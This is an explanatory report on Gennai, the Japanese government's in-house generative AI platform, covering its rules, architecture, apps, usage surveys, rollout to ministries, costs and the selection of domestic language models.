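# Gennai: the Japanese government's in-house generative AI platform

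## How the Digital Agency built Gennai for its own staff, 2023 to August 2025

Gennai (源内) is a generative AI platform for Japanese civil servants. Officials use it in a web browser to chat with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to instructions. It also offers several dozen smaller apps for particular tasks, such as translating a letter or searching ministers' past statements to parliament. Japan's Digital Agency, which is responsible for digital policy and shared government systems, opened Gennai to its own staff of about 1,200 in May 2025. Since May 2026 it has been extending the platform to about 180,000 officials in all ministries.

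The platform's official English spelling is GENAI. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI* page derives the name from "generative AI" and gives its pronunciation as "Gennai". According to a case study produced partly by AI for Apolitical, a network for public servants, the name also refers to Hiraga Gennai, an inventor and polymath of the Edo period (1603 to 1867).

When the Digital Agency (2025) announced Gennai's first results, it said it had built the platform because national and local government would have to use AI to keep public services going with a shrinking, ageing population and too few workers. The 2021 law that set up the agency also gives it oversight of the state's IT systems, which put it in a good position to act.

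### The rules before and around Gennai

In 2023 ministries could use ChatGPT and similar services under an agreement between them that was based on reporting and consent. *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024) is the official guidance, a set of questions and answers from June 2023 that a lawyer's website reproduced the following year. It covers when a ministry had to report a planned use to the government's AI Strategy Team and why it needed the team's approval. It uses "generative AI" broadly, to include the image generator Stable Diffusion and the translation service DeepL as well as ChatGPT. An October 2023 version added questions about logging prompts, assessing risks and handling "confidentiality level 2" information, the middle class of sensitive government information.

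The agency ran workshops and technical trials of generative AI from 2023. Apolitical reports that officials could not judge whether the technology was useful without using it on confidential material. This is easy to believe, because much of what a ministry drafts is confidential until the ministry publishes it. The agency built a platform in-house to get around this problem.

General rules arrived on 27 May 2025, twenty days after the agency had opened Gennai to all its staff. They form a binding guideline on buying and using generative AI, デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), issued by the executive committee of the Digital Society Promotion Council. The guideline replaced the 2023 agreement. Each ministry must now appoint a chief AI officer, who promotes the use of AI, keeps track of every generative AI system in the ministry and reports about once a quarter to an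 expert advisory board. The same officer decides whether a planned use is high-risk, with the help of a short checklist:

- who will use the system
- whether a mistake could do serious harm
- whether the system handles confidential or personal data
- whether an official judges the output before anyone acts on it

The committee revised the guideline in June 2026, with most of the changes in force from 1 September. The revised guideline (2026) extends the detailed rules from text to images and speech. The general oversight arrangements cover AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps towards a goal, but there are no detailed rules specific to agents yet. The revision also drops the checklist question about confidential data, so a system no longer scores as riskier for handling such data. One worked example, an app that answers emails automatically with no official reading the replies, counts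 as high-risk even where a mistake would do little harm.

### From the browser to the model

Officials at the Digital Agency open Gennai from the staff portal, using the same login for both. Its web interface is adapted from Generative AI Use Cases, open-source software from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to the agency's September 2026 slide deck, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について*, Gennai's developers added tools for managing teams and for plugging in new apps as separate small services. An official picks an app and types a request or attaches a file. The app sends this to a model and returns the answer. Some apps first search a store of documents, which may be a ministry's own manuals or a shared collection of laws, white papers and official gazettes.

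In summer 2025 staff could choose between three models, one from Amazon and two from the American company Anthropic. The models run on Government Cloud, the set of approved commercial cloud services for Japanese government systems. These services have passed ISMAP, the government's security assessment scheme for cloud services. Under the revised guideline, a cloud company that has registered its generative AI platform with ISMAP does not normally need to register each model on it. The assessment therefore covers how the platform protects data, not whether a given model answers correctly, and ministries still have to take the guideline's other precautions.

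Digital Agency officials may enter information up to confidentiality level 2 into Gennai. The practical difference from free public chatbots is that officials ordinarily may not enter any confidential information into a service offered on standard terms. According to the agency's May overview of the rollout, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), the level 2 limit applies inside the agency, and other ministries set their own limits, which can be stricter. The guideline does not cover designated state secrets or sensitive security material.

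Apolitical describes Gennai as a "closed, government-only environment" in which everything officials type stays inside government systems. Some evidence supports parts of this description. Outsiders cannot open the staff portal, and the agency states in the September 2026 deck that the models process data within Government Cloud in Japan, under contracts that forbid using officials' inputs or the models' outputs for training. These are the agency's own statements, from a list of design principles published sixteen months after the launch, so they do not establish how the first version worked.

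The description of Gennai as "closed" seems well supported if it means restricted access and contractual protection, but not if it means isolation from the internet. Government Cloud is commercial infrastructure. In *ガバメントクラウドでの生成AI活用とガバナンス*, the agency's chief cloud officer, Yamamoto (2025), lists AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as its suppliers, with the Japanese company Sakura Internet preparing to join. Some of the apps also reach the public internet. In summer 2025, one searched the web for recent news and another extracted the contents of any page whose address the user supplied. The agency does not describe a physically separate network in its usage report or its 2026 slides, or explain there how much of an official's text a web-search app passes on.

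### The apps

Gennai's apps come in two kinds. General apps offer functions useful in any office, such as chat, drafting, summaries, translation, transcription and spreadsheet formula suggestions. Administrative apps, most of them written by Digital Agency staff, are for tasks specific to government. One, nicknamed Lawsy, writes detailed reports in answer to legal questions. Another searches the record of the Diet, Japan's parliament, for past government answers on a topic. A proofreading app checks drafts against the official style for government documents, and several help apps answer questions about internal systems for expenses, equipment and electronic approvals.

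The catalogue has grown steadily, though the agency does not always count the same things in its totals. In August 2025 it had 20 administrative apps. The Digital Agency's February 2026 catalogue, *源内で提供されるAIアプリ一覧* (2026), lists 25 working apps of both kinds, and the May 2026 overview lists 31. The agency's rounded figure for fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026) is about 30. A Digital Agency deck for a panel on the civil service (2026) gives a total of over 40 by August 2026.

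The newer apps tend to take on longer jobs. One applies a model to each row of a spreadsheet of up to 100,000 rows. Another traces the history of a policy through laws, Diet answers and advisory reports, and gives its sources and how confident it is. A third handles what Japanese office workers jokingly call "god Excel", spreadsheets laid out to look like paper forms, which no program can analyse until someone rebuilds them as ordinary tables. An app to draft Diet answers was still in development that August.

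### One expense question, step by step

Several of the help apps use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds relevant documents and the model then answers from them. Suppose an official back from a trip to Osaka wants to know whether she can claim a taxi fare because the last train had gone. She types her question into the help app for SEABIS, the government's system for travel expenses and fees. A system of this type usually works as follows.

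Before she asks, someone has cut the manuals and lists of common questions into short passages and put them into a searchable index. When her question arrives, a search program picks out the few passages that match it best. The app pastes these into an instruction to the model, together with her question, and the model writes a reply based on those passages. She reads the reply and files her claim.

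An error can enter at each of these points. The index may hold last year's manual, or splitting the manual into passages may separate a rule from its exception. The search may pick a passage about taxis on foreign trips, and the model will then accurately summarise the wrong rule. The manuals may also not cover her case, because a manual for an expense system mostly explains which button to press, while the rules on travel costs determine whether she is entitled to the fare. If the passages contain no answer, the model should report that, but it may instead generate a plausible one. Finally, the official may not check the answer.

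Staff ran into some of these problems in the first months. One complained that the Diet search missed recent debates because the official minutes can take over a month to appear online. Another blamed crude source data for the poor results of an app that suggests which unit should handle a task. Retrieval makes a correct answer more likely. It also gives the official something to check the answer against if the app shows its sources, but several users complained that Gennai did not. Apolitical's description of retrieval as the feature that makes the output "reliable enough to use" therefore seems too strong. Under the revised guideline's model rules for ministries, officials should check facts in proportion to the risk and not use an output when in doubt.

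### The first three months

On 29 August 2025 the Digital Agency (2025) published usage figures for May to July. About 950 of its roughly 1,200 staff had used Gennai at least once, for a total of more than 65,000 uses, or about 70 per user. One use is roughly one prompt.

Seventy sounds like a lot, but there were 61 working days between 7 May, when the whole agency gained access, and the end of July. The average user therefore sent a little over one prompt per working day. Even this overstates what was typical, because a minority did most of the prompting:

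| Uses in three months | People | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 178 | 19% |
| 5 to 9 | 126 | 13% |
| 10 to 29 | 232 | 25% |
| 30 to 99 | 224 | 24% |
| 100 or more | 184 | 19% |

The median user falls in the band from 10 to 29 uses, which is at most one prompt every two working days. The 184 heaviest users must have produced more than half of the total, because everyone else would account for only about 31,000 uses even at the top of their bands.

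Four in five staff had tried Gennai, but on average only about 29% used it in a given week, with the weekly number ranging from 292 to 385 people. That number stayed fairly steady until late July, which supports the agency's view that part of the staff had come to use Gennai regularly. Weekly prompts, however, fell from a peak of 6,907 in the week of 26 May to about 3,900 to 4,600 for most of July. The agency mentions staff transfers, busy periods, changes to the interface and users' growing skill as possible reasons.

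Fewer prompts could be a good sign if they reflected growing skill, but a count of uses cannot show whether they do. An official who gets a bad summary and asks for it again four times adds five uses, while one who gets a sound translation of a long report adds one. One survey respondent described telling the model that its draft deserved 60 points and should be improved to 80, and every such round would count as another use. The figures also don't show whether anyone used the output, whether it was correct, or how long the work would have taken otherwise. The agency concluded from the trial that generative AI was indispensable to government and effective in saving labour, but the counts show only that several hundred people found Gennai worth going back to.

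Use also differed by rank. Junior officials and specialists recruited from the private sector used Gennai heavily, while half of the officials at division-director level never used it. Directors may have less drafting to do, so they were not necessarily reluctant. But many of the people who approve documents had therefore never used the tool that helped draft some of them. The agency, which has its own digital specialists, is also probably more receptive to such a tool than most ministries.

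The agency ran an eight-question online survey from 31 July to 5 August. It asked people how often they used Gennai, how much it made their work more efficient, how satisfied they were and how much they would need it in future, and invited comments on good points, problems, concrete benefits and missing features. Of the 110 people who answered, 87 (79%) said that Gennai contributed to efficiency, including 24 who said it did so "greatly". Seventeen said it contributed little or nothing. Average scores for satisfaction and future need were both at least 3.7 out of 5.

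Later accounts, such as Apolitical's case study, cite the 79% without the sample size. The 110 respondents were about 9% of the staff, and they used Gennai more than most. Eighty of them, or 73%, said they used it daily or several times a week, whereas the usage log shows that fewer than a third of all staff used it even once in an average week. The survey therefore mostly records what keen users thought. They gave specific examples of time saved: ten minutes per set of meeting notes, perhaps half an hour to an hour by asking a help app instead of reading the manual, and several hours on writing a spreadsheet macro. These are their own estimates, and nobody timed the work.

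Even keen users had many complaints. Some did not know which of the many apps to choose, so they stayed with chat. Gennai translated only part of long PDFs and limited the size of attachments. Several users reported that it made false statements in a confident tone or failed to supply references when asked. The most persistent complaint was that the models were old and weaker than the ones respondents used privately. By October 2025, the agency had replaced both Anthropic models with newer versions, according to *ガバメントAIの取組について* (2026), a Digital Agency slide deck for the advisory board.

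## The rollout to all ministries and the first survey of its users, December 2025 to October 2026

The government developed plans in late 2025 to extend Gennai beyond the Digital Agency. On 21 November the cabinet approved an economic package that included tests of government AI in everyday administration, according to the agency's January 2026 briefing. At a meeting of the government's AI Strategic Headquarters on 19 December, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae gave ministers seven instructions, the first of which was to make full use of Gennai and open it to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026.

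Four days later the cabinet approved the AI Basic Plan, the first under Japan's AI law of May 2025. It committed the government to using AI itself before urging others to use it. Staff at ministry headquarters were to get generative AI quickly, and staff in regional offices later. The plan also promised a mechanism to get senior officials and managers to lead by example. Such a mechanism may be necessary, since half of the Digital Agency's own division directors never used Gennai in the 2025 trial.

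### What ministries used before

All ministries already had at least one generative AI system in use by the end of September 2025, and 17 of the 25 offered generative AI across the whole ministry, according to the Digital Agency's *2025年度第2回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), a summary of the ministries' regular reports. The number offering it ministry-wide had risen to 18 by the end of December, according to the next summary. Ministries reported no "risk cases" in either period, though this depends on their noticing problems and disclosing them.

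For many officials, then, Gennai was a second or third tool, which affects how much of any time saved in the pilot can be credited to it.

### From several hundred testers to 100,000 officials with access

In January 2026, officials in 19 ministries began trying Gennai. They numbered several hundred, according to AiSeek's *Japan to launch major trial of Genai AI platform* (2026), a machine-written summary of official material. In March, the agency announced the large-scale pilot in *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI" targeting 180,000 Employees*. The pilot runs from May 2026 to March 2027, with full-scale use to follow in fiscal 2027.

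The 180,000 staff work in 39 bodies, including agencies attached to ministries. They include all headquarters staff and some regional office staff. Japan has about 590,000 national public servants, according to figures in the agency's March plan, so the pilot covers a little under a third of them.

The formal start was on 28 May, but several ministries had Gennai well before that. The agency's May overview gives the order in which they joined:

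| When | Main bodies joining | Officials with access |
|---|---|---|
| By end of March | Agriculture (headquarters), Environment, Cabinet Office, National Police Agency | |
| April | Internal Affairs, Justice, Supreme Court (part), Consumer Affairs Agency | |
| May | Finance, Foreign Affairs, Transport, Cabinet Secretariat, Agriculture (regional offices) | About 100,000 on 29 May |
| Planned from June | Defence, Education, Health and Labour, Economy, regional tax offices | About 80,000 more |

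The 180,000 figure is therefore the number of officials the pilot is supposed to reach. About 100,000 people, including the Digital Agency's own staff, had access to Gennai on 29 May, which roughly met Takaichi's target. Neither figure measures how many people use it.

The agency's September deck repeats the 180,000 figure but gives no newer count of officials with access and no count of users. In *Government AI GENAI Official Logo Released*, a notice published after the launch, the agency said it was still expanding the pilot towards 180,000. The agency can count users, because it has built a dashboard for monitoring Gennai across several organisations and in 2025 published weekly figures from the usage log for its own staff. The best public evidence on use in the pilot is a survey.

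### Who pays

The money for the pilot comes from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which set aside 4.4 billion yen for the whole Government AI programme, including new apps, datasets, research and promotional videos. The telecoms company KDDI runs user support, NTT Data develops the platform, and NTT Docomo Business is building the app for drafting Diet answers. NTT Data is also working with the labour ministry on apps for checking employers' action plans, assessing applications for official certification of employers, and advising on workplace disputes.

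Dividing the budget of 4.4 billion yen by 180,000 officials gives about 24,000 yen each, but this isn't a usable cost per user because the agency's plans do not split the budget by project. Its project list also has no separate item for the fees that cloud companies charge each time a model runs. Those fees grow with use, so they could matter a lot if the pilot succeeds.

From fiscal 2027, each ministry that uses Gennai must fund its use from its own budget. Ministries can use the service hosted by the Digital Agency or run their own version from the published source code, on their own infrastructure and at their own risk. A ministry loses little from unused accounts during the pilot, but once it pays, it will want to know what it gets in return. KDDI's contract includes gathering material to help the government judge whether Gennai should become a permanent shared platform.

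### Training, support and shared data

The Digital Agency's staff had built most of Gennai's apps and could ask a colleague when something went wrong, but a tax official in a regional office could not. For the pilot, the agency therefore bought from KDDI a support service that answers questions and a programme to get people using Gennai, with introductory sessions, hands-on training and short videos of tips. In March 2026 the agency also wrote a guide for first-time users, which keeps technical explanation to a minimum and covers security, prohibited uses and common questions.

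The agency expects ministries to tell staff about Gennai, change attitudes, and have their chief AI officers set a policy for its use. In June 2026 it included Gennai in a list of requests to all ministries, *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026), where it argues that ministries can use shared systems well only if they also redesign their work. This seems right, since a faster first draft will not save much of the total time if five people must still approve a routine letter.

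The other large addition is a collection of shared datasets that the agency is building for Gennai's retrieval apps, because a model relying only on its training may get details of Japanese law wrong or use old versions. By September 2026 the agency estimated the collection at 360,000 files, with more than 18 million pages and about 15.5 billion characters. It includes the May 1947 to February 2027 issues of the official gazette, where the government publishes new laws and notices.

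To make this material searchable, the contractor, the printing company TOPPAN, collects documents and clears the rights to use them. It then converts scanned pages into text by optical character recognition, cleans the result, and attaches metadata (information about each document). The software can misread old print, and a wrong digit in an article number may send a search to the wrong rule. A gazette from 1962 may contain a legible rule that the government repealed in 1985, and without dates in the metadata, the search cannot reliably tell it from the current one. A larger archive should help with questions about the history of a policy, but it also adds many more outdated passages that the search could retrieve by mistake for questions about current rules.

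### Local governments and the open-source release

Japan has about 2.8 million local public servants, far more than the national government employs, and the pilot does not cover them. On 24 April 2026 the agency released part of Gennai as open-source software, under a licence that allows commercial use. A city can now build a similar platform or hire a company to do it. The first release contains the web interface, the tools for managing teams and apps, and a selection of the apps.

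The code contains no language model and no shared datasets. The agency leaves out the datasets because it would otherwise have to clear the rights and keep every copy up to date. A city that downloads the code must arrange cloud servers, pay for a model, supply its own documents, and have someone look after the system. The agency plans to keep fixing the code for now but does not promise to do so permanently.

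Version 2.0 is due around February 2027. The agency plans to add its AI agent tools, the management system it uses to serve many organisations at once, the usage dashboard, and templates for running models on Sakura Internet's servers. It presented the plan at a national online briefing in August 2026 and invited companies to sell services based on Gennai to ministries and local governments.

The code may be less useful to town halls than to ministries. Local staff work on welfare, care for the elderly, local taxes, schools and disaster planning, and have no obvious use for the expense-system help app or the planned Diet-answer app. Many local systems also run on a separate government network with its own security rules. The agency lists connecting the two networks as an open problem in its September deck, as well as who would pay for the models if the state supplied them. The agency says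 in the deck that organisations have already built systems from the code, but does not say how many.

### Who answered the survey

From 21 August to 18 September 2026, the Digital Agency ran a 22-question online survey of officials in the organisations using Gennai, and it published the results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's news report *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) gives detailed figures from the agency's release, its summary slides and the minister's press conference.

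The agency received 6,439 valid responses, equal to about 3.6% of the officials the pilot is to cover. Of these, 2,467 came from headquarters and 3,972 from regional offices. Most respondents were of middling or junior rank, and about 8% were division directors. They used Gennai to very different degrees:

| Use of Gennai | People | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every day | 669 | 10% |
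| 3 to 4 times a week | 711 | 11% |
| 1 to 2 times a week | 1,698 | 26% |
| Rarely | 1,687 | 26% |
| Registered but never used it | 325 | 5% |
| Not registered | 1,349 | 21% |

The published figure of 31.2% for people who rarely or never use Gennai covers only respondents who had registered. Among all respondents, including those who had not registered, 52% used it less than once a week or not at all.

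This sample is much better than the 110 mostly keen users who answered in 2025, because it includes thousands of people who don't use the tool. It probably still over-represents users, since people who have never thought about Gennai have less reason to fill in a form about it. About 29% of Digital Agency staff used Gennai in an average week in 2025, whereas 48% of these respondents reported weekly use. Use may be higher in 2026, but it would be a little surprising if ordinary ministries had overtaken the agency that built the platform by so much.

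### What the weekly users reported

The agency asked about satisfaction and time only among the 3,078 respondents who used Gennai at least once a week. Of these, 16.0% were very satisfied and 55.7% somewhat satisfied, for the headline figure of 71.7%. Another 19.4% were neutral and 8.9% dissatisfied. The satisfied users were about a third of all respondents.

The 1,687 rare users presumably had some experience of Gennai, and some may have stopped because it did not help, so their ratings would have been more informative than those of people who had already chosen to use it every week. Leaving out officials who had never logged in makes some sense, because they could not rate it.

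The agency also asked weekly users how much the time they spent on tasks had changed since they started using Gennai for them. 54.4% reported saving at least an hour a week, and 34.6% reported little change, meaning less than an hour either way. From these answers, the agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week.

Nobody measured 110 minutes. The agency gave each answer a value, usually the midpoint of its band, and took the average. The following reconstruction applies that method to the published shares:

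| Reported change per week | Share of weekly users | Value used | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours or more saved | 3.2% | 10 hours | 19 minutes |
| 5 to 10 hours saved | 5.2% | 7.5 hours | 23 minutes |
| 3 to 5 hours saved | 10.9% | 4 hours | 26 minutes |
| 1 to 3 hours saved | 35.1% | 2 hours | 42 minutes |
| Little change | 34.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Don't know | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |
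| 1 to 3 hours added | 0.6% | −2 hours | −1 minute |
| 3 hours or more added | 0.1% | −3 hours | Less than −1 minute |

The total comes to 110 minutes, so the agency's arithmetic is correct. The agency also makes some cautious choices, counting "don't know" as no saving and everyone in the top band as saving exactly ten hours.

The average still depends heavily on the use of midpoints. It would fall to about 75 minutes if everyone who reported saving less than ten hours were at the bottom of their band, and rise to about 145 if they were all at the top. The 8.4% of weekly users who reported saving five hours or more contribute nearly 40% of the average. The median weekly user falls near the lower end of the one-to-three-hour band, perhaps at an hour and a quarter if answers are spread evenly within it.

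### How far to trust the 110 minutes

Jiji Press's *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026) attributes the average saving to government employees in general and reports that over half of "the respondents" saved at least an hour, but both figures apply only to weekly users. If the others saved nothing, the average across all 6,439 respondents would be about 53 minutes, and 26% would have saved an hour or more.

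The survey does not show that anyone worked shorter hours. The question was about time saved on particular tasks, and an official who drafts a briefing two hours faster may spend those two hours on another briefing. The Digital Agency reports that some staff used the time for deeper analysis or for work they previously could not get to.

The larger problem is that officials, as in 2025, had to estimate how long the same work would have taken without Gennai. They could easily remember the time it produced a usable table in one minute and forget an afternoon spent trying to get a usable answer. Some will also have compared Gennai with working by hand, and others with the AI system their ministry already had. If Gennai replaced an existing chatbot, officials would have saved most of that time anyway.

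The rollout offered a fairly natural comparison group, because some ministries got Gennai in March and others were not due to get it until June or later. During the spring, the agency could have timed a few common tasks in both groups, such as summarising a long report or preparing meeting notes, and had the quality checked independently. Ministries differ in many ways, so the result would not have been conclusive, but it would have been much stronger evidence than users' recollections. This comparison will no longer be possible once the remaining ministries have joined.

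The survey asked each person about their own work, so some of the time users reported saving may have become extra work for others. A careful respondent would subtract the time she spent correcting the model's draft, and 627 weekly users complained that output needed laborious correction. But she is less likely to subtract the time her director spent finding an error she missed. A model also makes it easier to write a longer document, which several other people then have to read.

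The positive answers still have some value, since thousands of officials would be unlikely to use a tool every week if they got nothing from it, and the benefits they chose are plausible. The most common was producing a first draft quickly instead of starting from nothing (1,498 mentions), followed by getting up to speed in an unfamiliar field (1,088) and finding information in large volumes of documents (1,059). One respondent described writing guidelines in-house in about three months, where the office used to pay a contractor and wait six months to a year. A case like this could be worth more than many small savings on emails, and the agency could check it against contracts and dates. The 110 minutes is best read as a summary of regular users' impressions, which is decent evidence that many of them find Gennai useful but weak evidence of how much time the government has saved.

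### Complaints and the agency's response

More than a third of weekly users, 1,136 people, had no particular complaint. The most common problem was inaccurate or unreliable answers, which 949 reported. Others did not know how to use Gennai or write a prompt (478), experienced slow processing or errors (428), or were unsure what information they could enter (304), partly because each ministry can set its own limit on confidential material.

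Of the 3,361 people who rarely or never used Gennai or had not registered, 1,166 said they did not know how to use it, the most common reason. Training may fix that, but it will do less for the 994 who regularly used another AI service or the 925 who saw no need for Gennai in their work. Only 53 cited a lack of encouragement from their boss or organisation, so pressure from above may achieve less than the AI Basic Plan assumes.

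The agency announced basic training for people who had not registered or seldom used Gennai. Regular users had mostly asked for examples and guides to writing prompts. The agency responded to complaints about accuracy and file handling by pointing to the agent tools it had launched on 20 October, which show the sources for their answers and accept much larger files. It also warned that a performance gap could open between staff who use AI and staff who don't.

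One official worried that work would shift from colleagues who cannot or will not use AI to those who can, so people who learned the tool would end up with more to do. In response, the agency promised to make answers easier to check and to publicise proper use, but this does little about how managers share out tasks. The agency plans a second survey for around January 2027 to look for changes since the agent tools arrived. It will then assess the pilot as a whole, about three months before ministries have to start paying for Gennai themselves.

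## The choice between American and Japanese models, October 2025 to December 2026

When ministries start paying for Gennai in April 2027, part of the bill will be for language models. Up to August 2026, the date of the latest public list, every model in Gennai's chat app came from Amazon or Anthropic, both American companies. The Digital Agency has been adding Japanese models since December 2025 and plans to buy some for fiscal 2027.

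### The models in the chat app

Officials choose a model from a short menu. It has changed as follows, according to the agency's January, February, May and August 2026 documents:

| Date | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 |
| February to May 2026 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 |

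Nova Lite is a small, cheap model. Haiku is the smallest of these Claude models and Opus the largest, so the arrival of Opus 4.8 partly addressed the 2025 complaint that staff had better models at home.

The menu covers only chat. Other apps have a model built in, and the agency does not always name it. In summer 2025 the web-search app was called "Gemini Playground", which suggests it used Google's Gemini, although no Google model appears on the chat menu.

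On 2 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a collaboration with the Digital Agency and described Gennai as "powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology", although staff had by then been using Gennai for five months with models from Amazon and Anthropic. The agency itself announced only that it planned to add a service based on an OpenAI model for its own staff and to explore developing government apps with the company. It gave no start date for the service. AiSeek's *デジタル庁、職員向け「源内」にOpenAIの最先端LLMを活用したサービスを追加へ* (2026) repeats the 2025 announcement as news from November 2026.

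No OpenAI model appears on any of the menus above or in the agency's February and May app catalogues. Officials probably could not choose one in Gennai's chat app on those dates, though one may have powered an app or been used in a small trial. In October 2025 OpenAI was still pursuing certification under the cloud security scheme ISMAP. This may have delayed the addition of its models, but neither OpenAI nor the agency has given a reason.

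### How the agency selected Japanese models

The first Japanese model in Gennai was PLaMo Translate, which the Tokyo company Preferred Networks developed to translate between Japanese and English. Digital Agency staff were to get it in December 2025 and other ministries from 2026. According to the Digital Agency's *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"*, the company designed and trained the model entirely in Japan, and it handles long texts and the vocabulary of government documents well. The notice includes no test results for the model's performance. The app runs within Government Cloud, and nothing officials type into it leaves that cloud.

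Gennai also kept a general translation app, which can use Claude and covers seven languages. Translation was a sensible first use for a domestic model because a specialised model can be useful without matching Claude at other tasks, and an official who reads both languages can check the result.

On 2 December 2025 the agency also invited Japanese companies and research institutes to offer models for a trial. The terms appear in the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026). An applicant had to:

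- run its model on Government Cloud, securely enough for confidentiality level 2 information
- supply it free of charge during fiscal 2026, although the agency was considering paying for the cloud servers
- provide benchmark results against the main foreign models, and explain how it limited false statements, bias and harmful output
- show that it had collected its training data legally and kept out pirated material
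- give technical support and let the agency publish part of the results
- state its terms if it wanted to charge from fiscal 2027

A model could count as "domestic" even if it was built on a foreign one, but applicants had to disclose whether they had built their model from scratch or on top of another. One model the agency selected, Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, is, judging by its name, a version of Llama 3.1 from the American company Meta. *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus* (Sekiguchi, 2026) observes that a model's development history, the legality of its training data and the protection of confidential information have become part of the procurement process.

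Each applicant also took a live online test, in which the agency revealed 50 questions and watched the company's model answer them. One sample question asked for the main contents of the 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty", which does not exist, so a good model should point that out. Another asked for the flaw in an argument that the government should restrict ice cream sales because drownings rise when sales do. Others covered administrative law, Japanese grammar, discriminatory premises, requests for illegal drugs, and Japan's history and official positions.

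Surprise questions make it hard for a company to tune its model to the test, and the invented treaty is a good check on a tool for drafting official documents. But the agency drew different questions at random for each company, so some may have had an easier set. The sample questions are also short, while officials often want help with long documents. The agency published no scores with the selection, so outsiders cannot tell how the Japanese models compared with the American ones or with each other.

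It selected seven models from 15 applications, according to *Japan's Digital Agency Selects 7 Domestic LLMs for Government AI Platform*, a short item on an AI news site. By May it had signed contracts for five:

| Company | Model selected in March 2026 | Model under contract in May |
|---|---|---|
| NTT Data | tsuzumi 2 | tsuzumi 2 |
| SoftBank | Sarashina2 mini | Sarashina3 mini |
| NEC | cotomi v3 | cotomi v3 |
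| Fujitsu | Takane 32B | Takane 32B |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 2.0 Prime | PLaMo 2.0 Prime |
| KDDI and ELYZA | Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B | None |
| Customer Cloud | CC Gov-LLM | None |

Two of the models have their size in their names. Takane 32B has 32 billion parameters, the values that a model learns in training, and Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B has 70 billion.

The agency has not explained the two missing contracts. Customer Cloud (2026) announced in March that it would continue technical coordination with the agency for the trial, so it apparently expected to take part. A model may have failed on Government Cloud, or a company may have decided that providing a year of free service would cost too much, but there is no evidence for either.

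### Blind tests on a Japanese cloud

Three of the five models (tsuzumi 2, Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime) are in a trial on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese service in Government Cloud. The trial is the government's first use of SAKURA Cloud within Government Cloud, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. The agency planned to prepare the test environment by August 2026 and run several rounds of tests from September to November with its own staff and staff from several ministries.

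The tests compare the Japanese models with those already in Gennai. An official makes a request in the chat app and sees answers from different models in random order, without the models' names. She then picks the answer she prefers. If she could see the names, she might favour a model for being Japanese or famous.

eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) points out that preferences cannot establish which model is most accurate or economical. An official who asks about an unfamiliar treaty may well prefer a confident but invented answer to a correct one saying that no such treaty exists. The agency also plans to assess reliability and cost-effectiveness, but eWeek reported that as of August the agency had not published the number of participants, the mix of tasks, or how it would count errors and costs.

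The agency can conclude more from a larger number of comparisons. If officials preferred a Japanese model in 55 of 100 independent comparisons, the result could easily be chance, but 550 of 1,000 would be hard to explain that way. The choice of model to compare it with matters at least as much. Beating Nova Lite would show that a Japanese model can compete with a small, cheap one, but beating Opus 4.8 would be far more impressive. An average across all the existing models would hide this difference.

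eWeek also recommends separating the performance of the models from that of SAKURA Cloud. An official who waits twenty seconds for an answer cannot tell whether the model is slow or has too few servers.

### AI sovereignty and its three tests

A foreign supplier could stop serving Japan, a risk that blind tests do not cover. This worry is central to the government's idea of AI sovereignty, which the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) set out in May. The party argues that owning a Japanese general-purpose model would not be enough, and that making every part of the technology in Japan is neither realistic nor strategic. It proposes "open AI sovereignty", under which Japan would secure autonomy, replaceability and resistance to being cut off in fields such as defence, critical infrastructure and government, and freely use the world's best technology elsewhere.

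The cabinet adopted much the same idea two months later. Its Priority Plan for a digital society, approved on 21 July, defines AI sovereignty as securing those three properties in each of four layers: data, computing, models and operation. The stated aim is to prevent heavy dependence on one country or company from limiting Japan's choices and leaving it in a subordinate position. The second AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet had approved a week earlier, presents Gennai as the embodiment of AI sovereignty. This was still mostly an aspiration, since the chat menu offered only models from Amazon and Anthropic.

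In plain terms, a system has autonomy if Japan controls how it works and who can see the data. It is replaceable if the government can switch to something else at a tolerable cost, and resistant to being cut off if it keeps running when a foreign company or government withdraws support. The following ratings are an independent analysis, not the government's:

| Set-up | Autonomy | Replaceability | Resistance to being cut off |
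|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on an American company's cloud | Weak | Good for chat, weaker for apps built around Claude | Weak |
| Japanese model on an American company's cloud | Mixed | Fairly good | Mixed |
| Japanese model on a Japanese cloud | Strong | Mixed | Strong against foreign decisions, weaker against a supplier's failure |

The first row describes most of Gennai's use so far. The agency's contracts keep processing in Japan and forbid training on officials' inputs, which helps in the data layer. But Anthropic controls the model and decides when to retire a version. Access could end because of a business decision, an American export rule or a safety concern. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown software flaws, as the Liberal Democratic Party recounts in its white paper. That decision was unrelated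 to Japan, but it shows that a government cannot count on access to a supplier's best model.

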